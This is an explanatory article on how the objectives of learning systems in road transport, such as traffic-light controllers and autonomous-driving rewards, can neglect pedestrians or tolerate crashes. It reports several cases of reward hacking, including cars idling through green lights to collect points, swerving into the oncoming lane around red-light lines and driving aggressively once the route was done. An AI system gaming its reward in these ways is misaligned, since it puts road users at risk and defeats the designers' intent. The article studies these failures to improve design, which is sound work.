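# Risks from the objectives of learning systems in road transport

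## How a traffic system learns from feedback, and where its objective comes in

Road transport increasingly relies on software that acts, measures the result and adjusts itself to improve a quantity that engineers chose in advance, such as travel time, delay or revenue. That quantity is the system's objective. Such software drives autonomous vehicles (AVs), times traffic lights, recommends routes, controls the speed of cars in a stream of traffic, and dispatches cars and sets fares for ride-hailing fleets. In all five uses, the system is not penalized for effects that its objective leaves out, however much they harm people on the road.

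Suppose a traffic light controller is scored only on shortening car queues. Stopping cars so that someone can walk across lengthens the queues and lowers the score, while the pedestrian's wait doesn't count. Unless a separate rule forces a crossing phase, the controller scores best by keeping pedestrians waiting. Researchers have often written objectives like this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control in Vehicular Networks* (Liang, Du and colleagues, 2018) based its objective only on vehicle waiting time. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of coordinated learning signals and found that only two counted pedestrians or other modes of travel in the score.

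A controller can neglect pedestrians even when its score counts their waiting time. In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) simulated a real junction in Greater Manchester and trained controllers on 30 different scores. One score added up the delay of cars and the waiting time of pedestrians with equal weight. In normal traffic, the controller trained on it made cars wait about 6 seconds on average and pedestrians about 850. Each test lasted 30 simulated minutes, so pedestrians who arrived at random moments and never got a green would have waited 900 seconds on average by the end. The controller had therefore almost stopped serving the crossings. With 95% of the weight on pedestrians, the average waits were 8 seconds for cars and 26 for pedestrians. A score that combined average car speed with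 a pedestrian term needed no such tuning and gave waits of about 8 seconds for cars and 16 for pedestrians.

The 850 seconds were probably due partly to the learning and not only to the formula. Pedestrians' waiting time kept adding to the penalty, so a controller that maximised this score should eventually have let them cross. Still, no other score produced shorter waits for cars in normal traffic, so anyone who looked only at the cars would have picked this controller.

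### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score and learns to act so that the total score rises. The Manchester controllers learned by going round this loop:

1. The controller reads its sensors. They show which stage of the lights is active, which stretches of lane have cars on them and whether anyone has pressed the crossing button, in 20 readings that cover the last 12 seconds.
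2. It takes an action. It can extend the current stage by 0.6 seconds or request a different one: north–south traffic, east–west traffic, or green for all the crossings and red for all the cars.
3. A formula, the reward function, turns what happened into a single number.
4. The training program compares the total score it had predicted for that action with the reward that actually came plus its estimate of what will follow, and moves the prediction towards the second figure. This changes the policy, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, because the controller normally picks the action with the highest predicted total.

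During training, the controller also takes some actions at random, since it cannot learn the value of a crossing phase it never tries. Each controller was trained on 1,500 simulated half-hours. The learning software operated the lights through a conventional signal controller, also simulated, which enforced minimum green times and safe changeovers. A bad objective could therefore cause endless waiting, but could not give cars and pedestrians a green on the same stretch of road at once. Some of these learned controllers have since run real traffic at the junction.

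Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, not the reward of one moment. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, write the sum as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

The table gives the symbols for a car and for a traffic light. The car's values come from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which collects published driving rewards. The car's task is to cross a junction where something blocks the view.

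| Symbol | Car at the junction | Traffic light in Manchester |
|---|---|---|
| $t$, the step | 0.2 seconds | one decision, as short as 0.6 seconds during a green |
| $r_t$, the reward at that step | −0.01 every step, −10 for a collision, +1 for reaching the far side | minus the weighted delay of cars and pedestrians |
| $\gamma$, the discount factor | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| $H$, the last step that counts | step 300, after 60 seconds | the end of a 30-minute run |

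The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1, and the formula multiplies a reward by it once for every step of delay. The car's +1 for arriving is worth 0.78 if it takes 5 seconds (0.99 to the power 25) and 0.61 if it takes 10. Discounting therefore favours the quicker crossing even without the penalty of 0.01 a step.

Together $H$ and $\gamma$ set the horizon, which is how far ahead the consequences of an action count towards the total score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that low values of $\gamma$ produce short-sighted behaviour and high values produce forward-looking behaviour. The horizon in seconds also depends on the length of a step. *Reward (Mis)design* lists a second driving system that also uses 0.99 but decides every 2 seconds. In both systems a consequence loses half its weight after 69 steps, which is 14 seconds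 for the first car and well over two minutes for the second. For the Manchester light this takes about three decisions, or roughly 2 seconds of extended green. Zhang and colleagues trained lights for a Melbourne street with a factor of 0.95 and decisions that each cover 30 to 70 seconds, so a consequence loses half its weight after 7 to 16 minutes.

Changing the discount factor $\gamma$ can reverse a decision even when the rewards stay the same. In a toy problem in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best policy takes the left branch of a fork when $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and the right branch when it is above. In another, the best policy goes left when $\gamma$ is very low or very high and right in between, so a longer horizon does not always shift behaviour in the same direction.

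### Three kinds of feedback

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes three paths by which information flows back to a learning system.

In control feedback, a system uses the current state of the world to choose its next action. Cruise control, for example, repeatedly reads the speedometer and adjusts the acceleration, while the rule linking the two stays the same. Behavioural feedback changes the rule itself based on results. The Manchester controllers received behavioural feedback throughout training, as data on past waits and queues changed the policy that would time the next green light.

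Exo-feedback is a change in the surrounding world that the system causes but its own model leaves out. A likely example comes from Los Gatos, California, where drivers congested suburban streets. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues trace this congestion indirectly to routing algorithms that had predicted a short cut that scaled poorly. A route that is quick for the first few cars becomes slow when the software recommends it to everyone. If the routing model treated the traffic on those streets as fixed, it could not have predicted the jam that its own recommendations caused.

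The line between exo-feedback and the other two kinds of feedback depends on the model. Engineers could in principle include drivers' reactions in the model, and the system could then learn to plan for them if its observations were rich enough and its horizon long enough. But Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues think some exo-feedback is unavoidable in practice.

A system can learn from feedback in this way without anyone calling it RL. In ordinary supervised learning, a model learns to predict from a set of examples. *Long-term Planning by Short-term Prediction* (2016), a paper on driving, identifies one difference from RL, which is that these predictions have no effect on the environment. Once the model is deployed, however, they can affect it. For example, a navigation service might predict travel times and retrain its model every month. Its predictions send drivers down particular streets,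 and the engineers fit the next model to data from those trips. This is the same loop as at the traffic light, but it is slower and people carry out the update. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues call this "human-driven RL". They note that repeated retraining can work well in idealised settings, but that repeating a process designed for static systems can also produce dynamics that are hard to manage.

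Such a service has an objective too, even if nobody wrote a reward function. The objective lies in how the service turns predictions into advice. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues point out that the same traffic model leads to different suggested routes depending on whether the service picks the earliest arrival or the lowest fuel consumption.

### Four design choices and their risks

Designers make many choices before a system starts learning. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues identify four of them and name a risk for each. Their driving examples are mostly thought experiments, so they show how a harm could arise but not how often it does.

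The first choice is the horizon. If an AV learning to avoid obstacles has too short a horizon, it may learn to brake hard just before a stop sign, because the sign doesn't affect its score until then. This wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively, which may make the road less safe. If the horizon is too long, the car may learn to drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a congested junction miles ahead, and the drivers behind may respond with road rage, or crash. However, it would learn to drive this slowly only if the reward also gave enough weight to fuel or smoothness, and a penalty for each second of travel would encourage it to drive faster.

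The planning horizon also determines which task the car is performing. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) observe that "minimise travel time" leads to quite different behaviour depending on whether the car has to stay in a lane, get through a contested junction or cross a city. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues call the associated risk "inappropriate flow", a phrase they adapt from research on privacy. A system that plans further ahead needs information from parts of life that used to have separate norms and laws, and the designer may connect those parts without anyone having agreed to it.

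Defining a reward creates a risk of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. This happens because the outcome people want is hard to measure, so designers reward a measurable substitute, called a proxy. For example, nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, but everyone agrees that hitting things is bad, so designers can reward an AV for avoiding accidents. A car that never leaves its parking space would then score very well. Designers can look for such problems by removing one term of the reward at a time and watching how the behaviour changes. This shows which terms dominate, but it may leave several workable rewards that reflect different ideas of what the system is for.

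Designers also prune information, which means restricting what the system can observe or do so that it learns faster or more reliably. An AV at a four-way stop might go only by its distance from other vehicles and ignore a pedestrian's gaze, a driver's hand signal or a horn. This saves the designer effort, but road users who relied on those signals have to find another way to make themselves understood. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues call the risk here "regulatory capture", a term economists normally use for an agency that ends up serving the industry it oversees. The paper's concern is that a fleet could become so dominant that its sensors are the main interface to the road and public bodies start rebuilding streets to suit them, a step towards what they regard as private control of public roads. That outcome goes far beyond ignoring a hand signal, and it depends at least as much on market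 power as on sensor design.

The last choice is whether to train multiple agents. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several learners act in the same environment and affect one another's results, as neighbouring traffic lights or the cars of a fleet do. Each learner can come to anticipate the others, which lets the system plan for some exo-feedback. The paper links the risk of training multiple agents to Goodhart's law, the idea that attempts to control a metric may backfire once others learn to respond strategically. Learning systems can respond to one another faster than a regulator can step in. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues cite a precedent from finance, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly erased a trillion dollars of market value. Lambert and colleagues imagine roads where most cars are autonomous and these all minimise their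 transit time, crowding out the remaining human drivers and upsetting accepted driving customs.

### Measuring safety, efficiency and equity

Whether an objective has harmed anyone depends partly on what is counted, and for whom. Safety here means the rate of crashes, injuries or dangerous encounters per trip, kilometre or crossing. Serious crashes are rare, so studies often count near-misses or conflicts instead. Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a campus road in Charlotte, North Carolina, and counted how often cars and pedestrians had to negotiate the right of way at crossings without signals. The average rose from 1.8 at half the usual traffic to 28.1 at two and a half times the usual level. This count is a proxy for safety and does not measure injuries.

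Efficiency is how much time, fuel or money travel takes. The result depends on the unit used for averaging, because an average per vehicle gives a full bus the same weight as a car carrying one person, and leaves out pedestrians.

Equity is how safety and efficiency are distributed among groups. The groups can be neighbourhoods or types of road user, such as drivers, bus passengers and vulnerable road users (people outside a protective vehicle, such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users). Assessing equity requires separate figures for each group, because a single average can hide large differences between them. At the Manchester junction, the separate figures were 6 seconds and 850 seconds.

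A total that counts every person equally still does not measure equity in this sense. Zhang and colleagues describe their Melbourne controller as equitable because its reward gives equal weight to each person held up, whether in a car, on a bus or on foot. In an off-peak test, it delayed the average traveller by 87 seconds, compared with 126 under an existing learning method, but pedestrians waited 77 seconds instead of 46. The researchers attribute the longer pedestrian waits to people in vehicles far outnumbering those on foot, which led the controller to favour vehicle flow. In a sum over people, small savings for a large group can outweigh a long wait for a small one. One way to limit this is to penalise the longest waits disproportionately. The signal controller in *DeCoR* (2026) scores vehicles and pedestrians separately and applies an exponential penalty to extreme delays.

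## How a driving reward weighs crashes against progress

Most reward functions for self-driving cars add up several terms, such as points for progress, a deduction for a rough ride and a penalty for a crash. Because the terms are added, progress can offset a crash. If a metre of progress earns 1 point and a crash loses 100, then 100 metres of progress make up for one crash. A car that learns well will weigh crashes against progress at that rate, even if its engineers chose the two numbers separately and never compared them.

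Some driving rewards give crashes very little weight. "CARLA: An Open Urban Driving Simulator" (2017), which introduced a simulator that many later studies use, describes a car trained on a reward with five terms. The car earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to its destination and 0.05 for each km/h it gains. It loses 2 points for driving entirely onto the pavement or entirely into the opposite lane, and proportionally less for a partial overlap. The last term subtracts 0.00002 times the new collision damage, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Wrecking the car therefore subtracts only 0.00002 points, as many as the car earns by getting a fiftieth of a millimetre closer to its destination. A crash also ends the trip, so the car loses the points it could still have earned, but it keeps the points it already has.

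### Published rewards that favoured crashing

W. Bradley Knox and colleagues examined this reward and others in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers on RL for driving from leading robotics, machine learning and driving venues. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions. The papers are academic and the newest is from 2020, so the findings may not apply to later work or to the software in commercial cars.

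For each reward, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. On a 1 km route, the CARLA reward gave 501 points for the crash and 0 for staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which the researchers say should not be held to real-world safety standards. Without it, six of the eight remaining rewards scored the crash higher.

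A reward can also penalise waiting too heavily. In one of the papers, from 2020, the car lost points for any gap between its speed and a desired speed. According to the figures in Knox's appendix, it lost about 10 points a second for standing still when the desired speed was 60 km/h, and 50 for a crash. Waiting five seconds was therefore as bad as crashing, unless the car first lowered its desired speed, which it was able to do. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe what can happen when an obstacle blocks the road. A human driver would wait, but a car that loses points for every idle second may score better by driving into the obstacle. They also criticise the many rewards that give the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

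### The indifference point

Staying parked should beat a certain crash, but everyone who travels accepts some risk of crashing. To measure how much risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues calculated its indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If $p$ is the probability that a trip succeeds and $G$ is the total score of each outcome, the indifference point satisfies

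$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

The car also covers half a route on the trip that ends in the crash, so the distance per crash is the route length times the sum of this number and one half.

If a 10 km trip is worth 100 points and a crash halfway earns half credit minus a penalty of $C$, a parked car scores 0, a successful trip scores 100 and a crash scores $50 - C$. With a penalty of 1,000, the car needs 9.5 successful trips per crash to break even with staying parked. Including the 5 km driven before the crash, that is 100 km. In general, the break-even distance is $C/10$ km, because the car earns 10 points per kilometre and needs $C$ points to offset a crash.

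| Crash penalty | Distance per crash at which driving and parking score the same |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5 km (every trip ends in a crash) |
| 1,000 | 100 km |
| 248,000 | 24,800 km (human drivers in San Francisco) |
| 8.29 million | 829,000 km (US average for police-reported crashes) |
| 10 million | 1 million km |

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) quotes the two human crash rates for comparison with its simulated cars.

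Only two of the nine rewards in Knox's study penalised crashes enough to have an indifference point. One was the junction reward from the previous section, which gives 1 point for arriving, deducts 10 for a collision and deducts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds. For a junction with a clear view, Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of 20 metres that takes 4 seconds. A successful crossing scores 0.8, waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1 and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Driving and waiting therefore have the same average score at about five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 km.

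The other reward, for driving through crowds, deducted $1000\,(v^2 + 0.5)$ points for a collision at $v$ metres per second. At the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second, a trip with a crash scores about −2,342, compared with −120 for standing still for two minutes and −31 for a successful trip. (The appendix prints −516 for the crash, but its final result follows from −2,342.) Driving therefore scores the same as standing still when there are 25 successful trips of 40 metres per crash, or one crash every 1.02 km.

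Knox and colleagues compared these figures with an estimated crash rate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17, which they calculated by multiplying the crash rate of US drivers of that age by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers would be acceptable under even the most cautious reward, the one for crowds.

Distance travelled per crash is a harsh measure for a task that consists of a single junction, because ordinary driving includes long, easy stretches. Even with only one such junction per kilometre, a car that made five successful crossings for every crash would still crash every 5 or 6 km.

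### What the exchange rate does in traffic

The indifference point is the crash risk at which driving and not driving would score equally, if those were the only options. A trained car can crash far less often than that, because it can usually avoid a crash while losing few points and then earn the rest. The exchange rate between crashes and progress matters most when driving safely takes more time.

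At the junction, the car loses 0.05 points for each extra second it waits. If it crashes, it loses 10 points and forfeits the point for arriving, a penalty equivalent to about 220 seconds of delay. Leaving discounting aside, waiting another second raises the car's expected reward only if it cuts the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 220. If the car ran a risk just below that at every junction, it would crash about once in 220 crossings.

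One way to choose the crash penalty deliberately is to put every term of the reward in dollars, as Knox and colleagues suggest. Governments already do this for deaths, using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. If the 100-point trip is worth $20 to the passenger, a point is worth 20 cents. A penalty of 1,000 points then prices a crash at $200, while the penalty for a death should be 58 million points. Most crashes kill nobody, but if one in a thousand killed one person, deaths alone would add 58,000 points to the average crash penalty, and the car would have to drive 5,800 km per crash for driving to be worth it. Counting injuries and damage would raise that figure.

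By the same method, if an hour is worth $20, a statistical life is worth 580,000 hours. With one death per thousand crashes, an average crash should weigh at least as much as 580 hours of delay. That is more than 9,000 times the 220 seconds of delay that a crash weighs in the junction reward. The $20 values and the share of fatal crashes are assumptions, but no plausible choice would eliminate the difference.

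Deciding how much to reward progress is also hard. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that always drops passengers halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both make the same average progress, so they would earn the same average reward if half a trip earned half credit, but the researchers would much rather use the second.

### Rewarding habits instead of results

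In 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in another two, the reward depended on how the car drove as well as on the results. For example, the system gained points for overtaking or for keeping a distance from other cars, or lost points for changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. This is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards as hints so that the system learns faster. An untrained system that gets points only on arrival may never arrive, and so may never learn anything.

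But the hint becomes part of the goal. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The racing-game researchers reported that their car missed the best line through the course partly because its reward kept it near the middle of the track.

Some forms of shaping avoid this. In a method from 1999 that Knox and colleagues cite, the designer gives every situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the destination, and pays the car only for changes in it:

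$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole trip the terms cancel in pairs. If $\Phi$ is zero after the trip ends, only $-\Phi$ of the starting point remains, which is the same for every policy. The hints can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. None of the eight closely studied papers that shaped their rewards separated the hints from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

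Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for any reward function, the first of which is about shaping. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What it catches | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a habit, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | A penalty for every lane change |
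| Order of preference | Two trips that the reward ranks the opposite way to people | A crash halfway scores more than staying parked |
| Indifference point | More tolerance of risk than people have | Driving pays at one crash every 0.11 km |
| Learnable loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that a trained car repeats because it scores well | Driving in circles to collect progress points again and again |
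| Missing attributes | Results that matter but do not affect the score | Harsh acceleration costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same result | A crash penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
| Trial and error | A reward adjusted until one training set-up behaves well | All eight research teams that described their process had done this |
| Incomplete description | Missing details that affect what the car learns | Nine of the ten closely studied papers |

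A reward adjusted by trial and error to suit one learning algorithm and a short training run may have unexamined effects with another algorithm, a longer run or a different road. Rewards also commonly omit attributes. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose rewards left out comfort.

### The case for a small penalty

Researchers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. A car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may learn to stay still because that earns a higher reward than driving. It then stops gathering the experience it needs to improve.

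Later experiments support part of this argument. In *DriveMind* (2025), cars trained with two older rewards that contained only penalties barely moved. Another hand-designed reward led to comfortable but often overly cautious driving, because large safety penalties dominated it. The first result shows that cars need some reward for progress, which is a weaker claim than that the crash penalty must be small.

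Knox and colleagues answer that the right crash penalty depends on how well the car already drives. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes every kilometre earns more reward by staying parked once the penalty exceeds 10. Once it has learned to drive 10,000 km between crashes, it will keep driving at any penalty up to 100,000. Designers could therefore start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, or start from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

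Low penalties are still common. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines points for distance and speed with penalties for leaving the lane centre and crashing. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for an accident and adds a weighted average of speed, lane and steering scores at every other step. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a successful trip earns 25 points, a crash with another vehicle loses 10 and a crash with a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15. On these terms alone, driving scores better on average than staying parked at 0 points as long as fewer than five trips in seven end in a crash with a vehicle. The system may have other safeguards, but with this reward, preventing crashes depends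 almost entirely on them.

### A reward built around finishing the route

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove most of the weights. It began with Roach, a popular older reward that adds up scores for the right speed, position and direction. Roach had a loophole, because a car stopped at a red light has the right speed, zero, and so earns points continuously. Lights in CARLA are red for long periods and green only briefly, so some cars learned to wait through the green and collect points at the next red. Most cars eventually stopped doing this in training, but they still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

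The replacement pays for one thing, the percentage of the route that the car completes:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points and no car can earn more by waiting. The factors $p_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the points for lesser faults. For example, the speeding factor falls gradually to zero at 8 km/h over the limit, and getting too close to a collision halves the reward for the next 500 simulator steps. A crash, a red-light violation or leaving the road ends the trip. $T$ is an extra penalty of 1 point for crashes and red-light violations. Jaeger and colleagues kept it small so that a car early in training would not lose points by starting to drive.

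The researchers scored the cars from 0 to 100 on CARLA routes, combining the share of the route completed with deductions for violations. The new system scored 64 and Roach 22. The new system's pedestrian collision rate was 0.01, compared with 0.45 for Roach, and its vehicle collision rate was 0.36, compared with 2.42. The reward explains only part of the difference, because the new system also trained on 30 times as much data and could see further. When both rewards were tested with the same amount of data, each in its better training setting, the simple reward scored 38 and Roach's 34. The simple reward's main advantage was that it kept working when each update processed more data, while Roach's score fell to 2. A conventional planner with hand-written rules still did best, at 73, although it drove more slowly and had information about the test scenarios that the learned systems lacked.

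The new reward fails Knox's second check. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points and loses 1, while a parked car gets 0. The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked at any crash rate, even if fog made a crash likely on every route. The cars still learned to avoid most crashes, because finishing the route earns 100 points.

The penalty for a crash also shrinks during the trip. A car that crashes with 90% of the route left loses 91 points, while one that crashes with 1% left loses 2. Jaeger and colleagues found a version of this problem in nuPlan, a simulator whose scenes last 15 seconds. A car could finish its route early and then had no more points to lose. Cars drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions, so the researchers added a constant bonus for every moment without a serious violation. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) treats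 points already earned differently. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces everything the car earned in that stretch with −5. The car cannot profit from the progress it made just before a crash, though it keeps points from earlier stretches.

Jaeger and colleagues returned to a weighted reward to get the highest possible nuPlan score. The benchmark weights progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. Training on the same ratio raised the score in reactive traffic from 90.6 to 93.1. This kind of reward did worse in preliminary tests in CARLA, because a car that stands still scores perfectly on everything but progress. Jaeger and colleagues do not recommend it for general use.

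### Learning to drive against copies of itself

In self-play, one policy controls many vehicles in a simulation and learns from all of them at once. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained such a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in less than ten days, on one machine with eight processors. The reward was ordinary, with points for reaching goals and penalties for collisions, harsh acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs. Unusually, each vehicle had its own random weights for these terms. When controlling a vehicle, the policy received that vehicle's weights but not those of the others, so it learned to drive under many different trade-offs between the terms and to cope with reckless drivers nearby.

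After training, the designer can then choose how heavily to weigh crashes against progress. A lower weight on red lights made the policy more likely to run them. With weights that put safety first for every vehicle, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. That is over three times the US average distance between police-reported crashes, but the comparison favours the software because every other driver in the simulation was the same cautious policy, and the researchers had largely left out the problem of recognising objects from camera images. In 44,097 scenes based on real traffic, the policy had 187 collisions. By the researchers' own analysis, it could have avoided only five of them and was at fault in those.

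Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy it. Their cars earn 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about 5 seconds apart. A collision subtracts $C(1 + 0.1v)$ points, where $C$ is a random weight between 0 and 1 and $v$ is the speed in metres per second. At the highest weight and 36 km/h (10 m/s), a crash subtracts 2 points, which is what a car earns from eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. The car also loses whatever it would have earned afterwards.

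The random weights showed how higher penalties affected crashes. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1, although only a tenth of vehicles had weights that low. The other vehicle's weight made little difference. Raising the penalty for hitting the edge of the road reduced such accidents only up to a weight of about 0.25. In this simulator, a very low penalty was dangerous, but raising an adequate one did not help. Sisask and colleagues suggest that, unless the weight is very low, the car has little to gain from hitting the edge.

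The researchers also found reward hacking. The simulator marked each red light with a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points for crossing it. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane to drive around the line. When the researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA, they attributed about 16% to this trick. Most of the rest arose because CARLA also counts as violations cases where a car has passed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light changes.

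Other faults came from what the reward left out. The reward had no term for giving way at stop lines, which in Tartu usually mean "yield". In 63 tests with one car on a main road and another on a side road, the cars never crashed, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one test. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not who has priority, which human drivers rely on. The reward also had no term for letting pedestrians cross, and the cars stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of tests. When someone was already crossing, 15% of cars drove over the crosswalk in front of the pedestrian.

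Sisask and colleagues used much smaller models and less training than Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, so more training might fix some of this. They propose better rewards for red lights and pedestrians, but admit that they have no general way to tell whether a car has yielded at a stop line. For such rules, they suggest also learning from human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly warns that policies that maximise a reward in self-play may behave unpredictably around people.

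A little human data can also reduce crashes when training is limited. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of tests among rule-following simulated traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving lowered the rate to 16.8%, while adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%. Training on 50,000 maps with no human data lowered it to 3.8%. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent benefit from self-play over training a single car in mixed traffic.

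### Setting a limit instead of a price

Designers can limit how often crashes happen instead of choosing a penalty for each one. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average driving score per trip of a policy $\pi$, without any crash penalty, and let $J_C(\pi)$ be its average number of crashes per trip. The task is then to maximise $J_R(\pi)$ while keeping $J_C(\pi)$ at or below a limit $d$. If trips are 10 km long and designers allow one crash per million kilometres, $d$ is one crash per 100,000 trips.

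The usual method, constrained RL, turns the limit back into a penalty and adjusts the penalty automatically:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The number $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier and acts as the price of a crash. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

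where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the car crashes too often, the price rises, and if it crashes less often than the limit allows, the price falls. A beginner can start with a price of zero, much as Knox and colleagues recommend.

Suppose the car has two ways of driving. The fast one averages 100 points per trip before crash penalties and crashes once in 50,000 trips, and the careful one averages 90 points and crashes once in 200,000. The fast style adds 10 points and 0.000015 crashes per trip, so it scores higher whenever the penalty per crash is below about 667,000 points. With a fixed penalty of 1,000, the car would drive fast and exceed the crash limit. The multiplier would instead rise to about 667,000, which few designers would have guessed.

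However, the best policy under this limit is to drive fast on a third of trips and carefully on the rest. This averages exactly one crash per 100,000 trips and earns more reward than always driving carefully, but the risk on the fast trips is twice the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, safe trips can offset dangerous ones. A car could likewise offset risky driving on one street with driving on empty motorways elsewhere. Designers can set a separate limit for each type of street or situation, but then they need enough data for each one.

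Once the car meets the risk limit, training no longer rewards it for becoming safer. If speed earns points, training will push the car's risk up to the limit. If no useful way of driving meets the limit, the penalty for exceeding it keeps rising until the car stops moving.

Very low limits are also hard to check. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy crashes no more than once per million kilometres takes about 3 million km of driving without a crash. The simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built covers 7.2 million km an hour, so it would need 25 minutes. A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving 100,000 km a year, would need almost four months, and any change to the policy would restart the count. Training therefore depends on simulated crashes, and the limit holds on real roads only as far as the simulation resembles them.

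### Ranking safety above speed

Another approach is to rank the goals and never trade one for another. The car first looks for the policies with the lowest crash risk, then picks the most law-abiding of these. It uses speed only to break remaining ties, so no amount of time saved can justify extra crash risk.

Applied strictly, this rule keeps the car parked, because every trip carries some risk. Designers therefore have to tolerate some risk, for example by treating all policies with fewer than one crash per 100,000 trips as equally safe. In the example with two driving styles, the car would then always drive carefully. But designers still have to decide how much risk a useful trip may carry, and they now do so by setting a threshold instead of an exchange rate.

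Applying the tolerance to pairs of policies also lets small increases in risk add up. If differences below one crash per million trips count as ties, policy B can tie with policy A on safety and be chosen because it is faster, and policy C can then replace B in the same way. After enough such steps, the chosen policy is much riskier than A, and a direct comparison with A would have ruled it out. A fixed threshold avoids this, but it needs accurate estimates of risk, since a small error can move a policy across it.

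Driving researchers often use a looser form of ranking. Jaeger and colleagues separate serious violations, which end the trip, from lesser ones, which a car may commit to avoid a crash. For example, a car may brake uncomfortably to avoid hitting someone. The ranking still isn't strict, because a crash near the end of a route loses the car only a couple of points.

Designers can also enforce the ranking outside the reward. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a safety layer that checks for collisions in the paths its learned policy proposes before the truck follows one. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, also works on top of the planning software and calculates the worst case for each manoeuvre. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning system that had built in these rules.

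These filters can rule out only the crashes they predict. The near-collision test in Jaeger and colleagues' reward, for example, projects all road users one second ahead at their current speeds, so it does not predict a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

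## How the objective divides risk among road users

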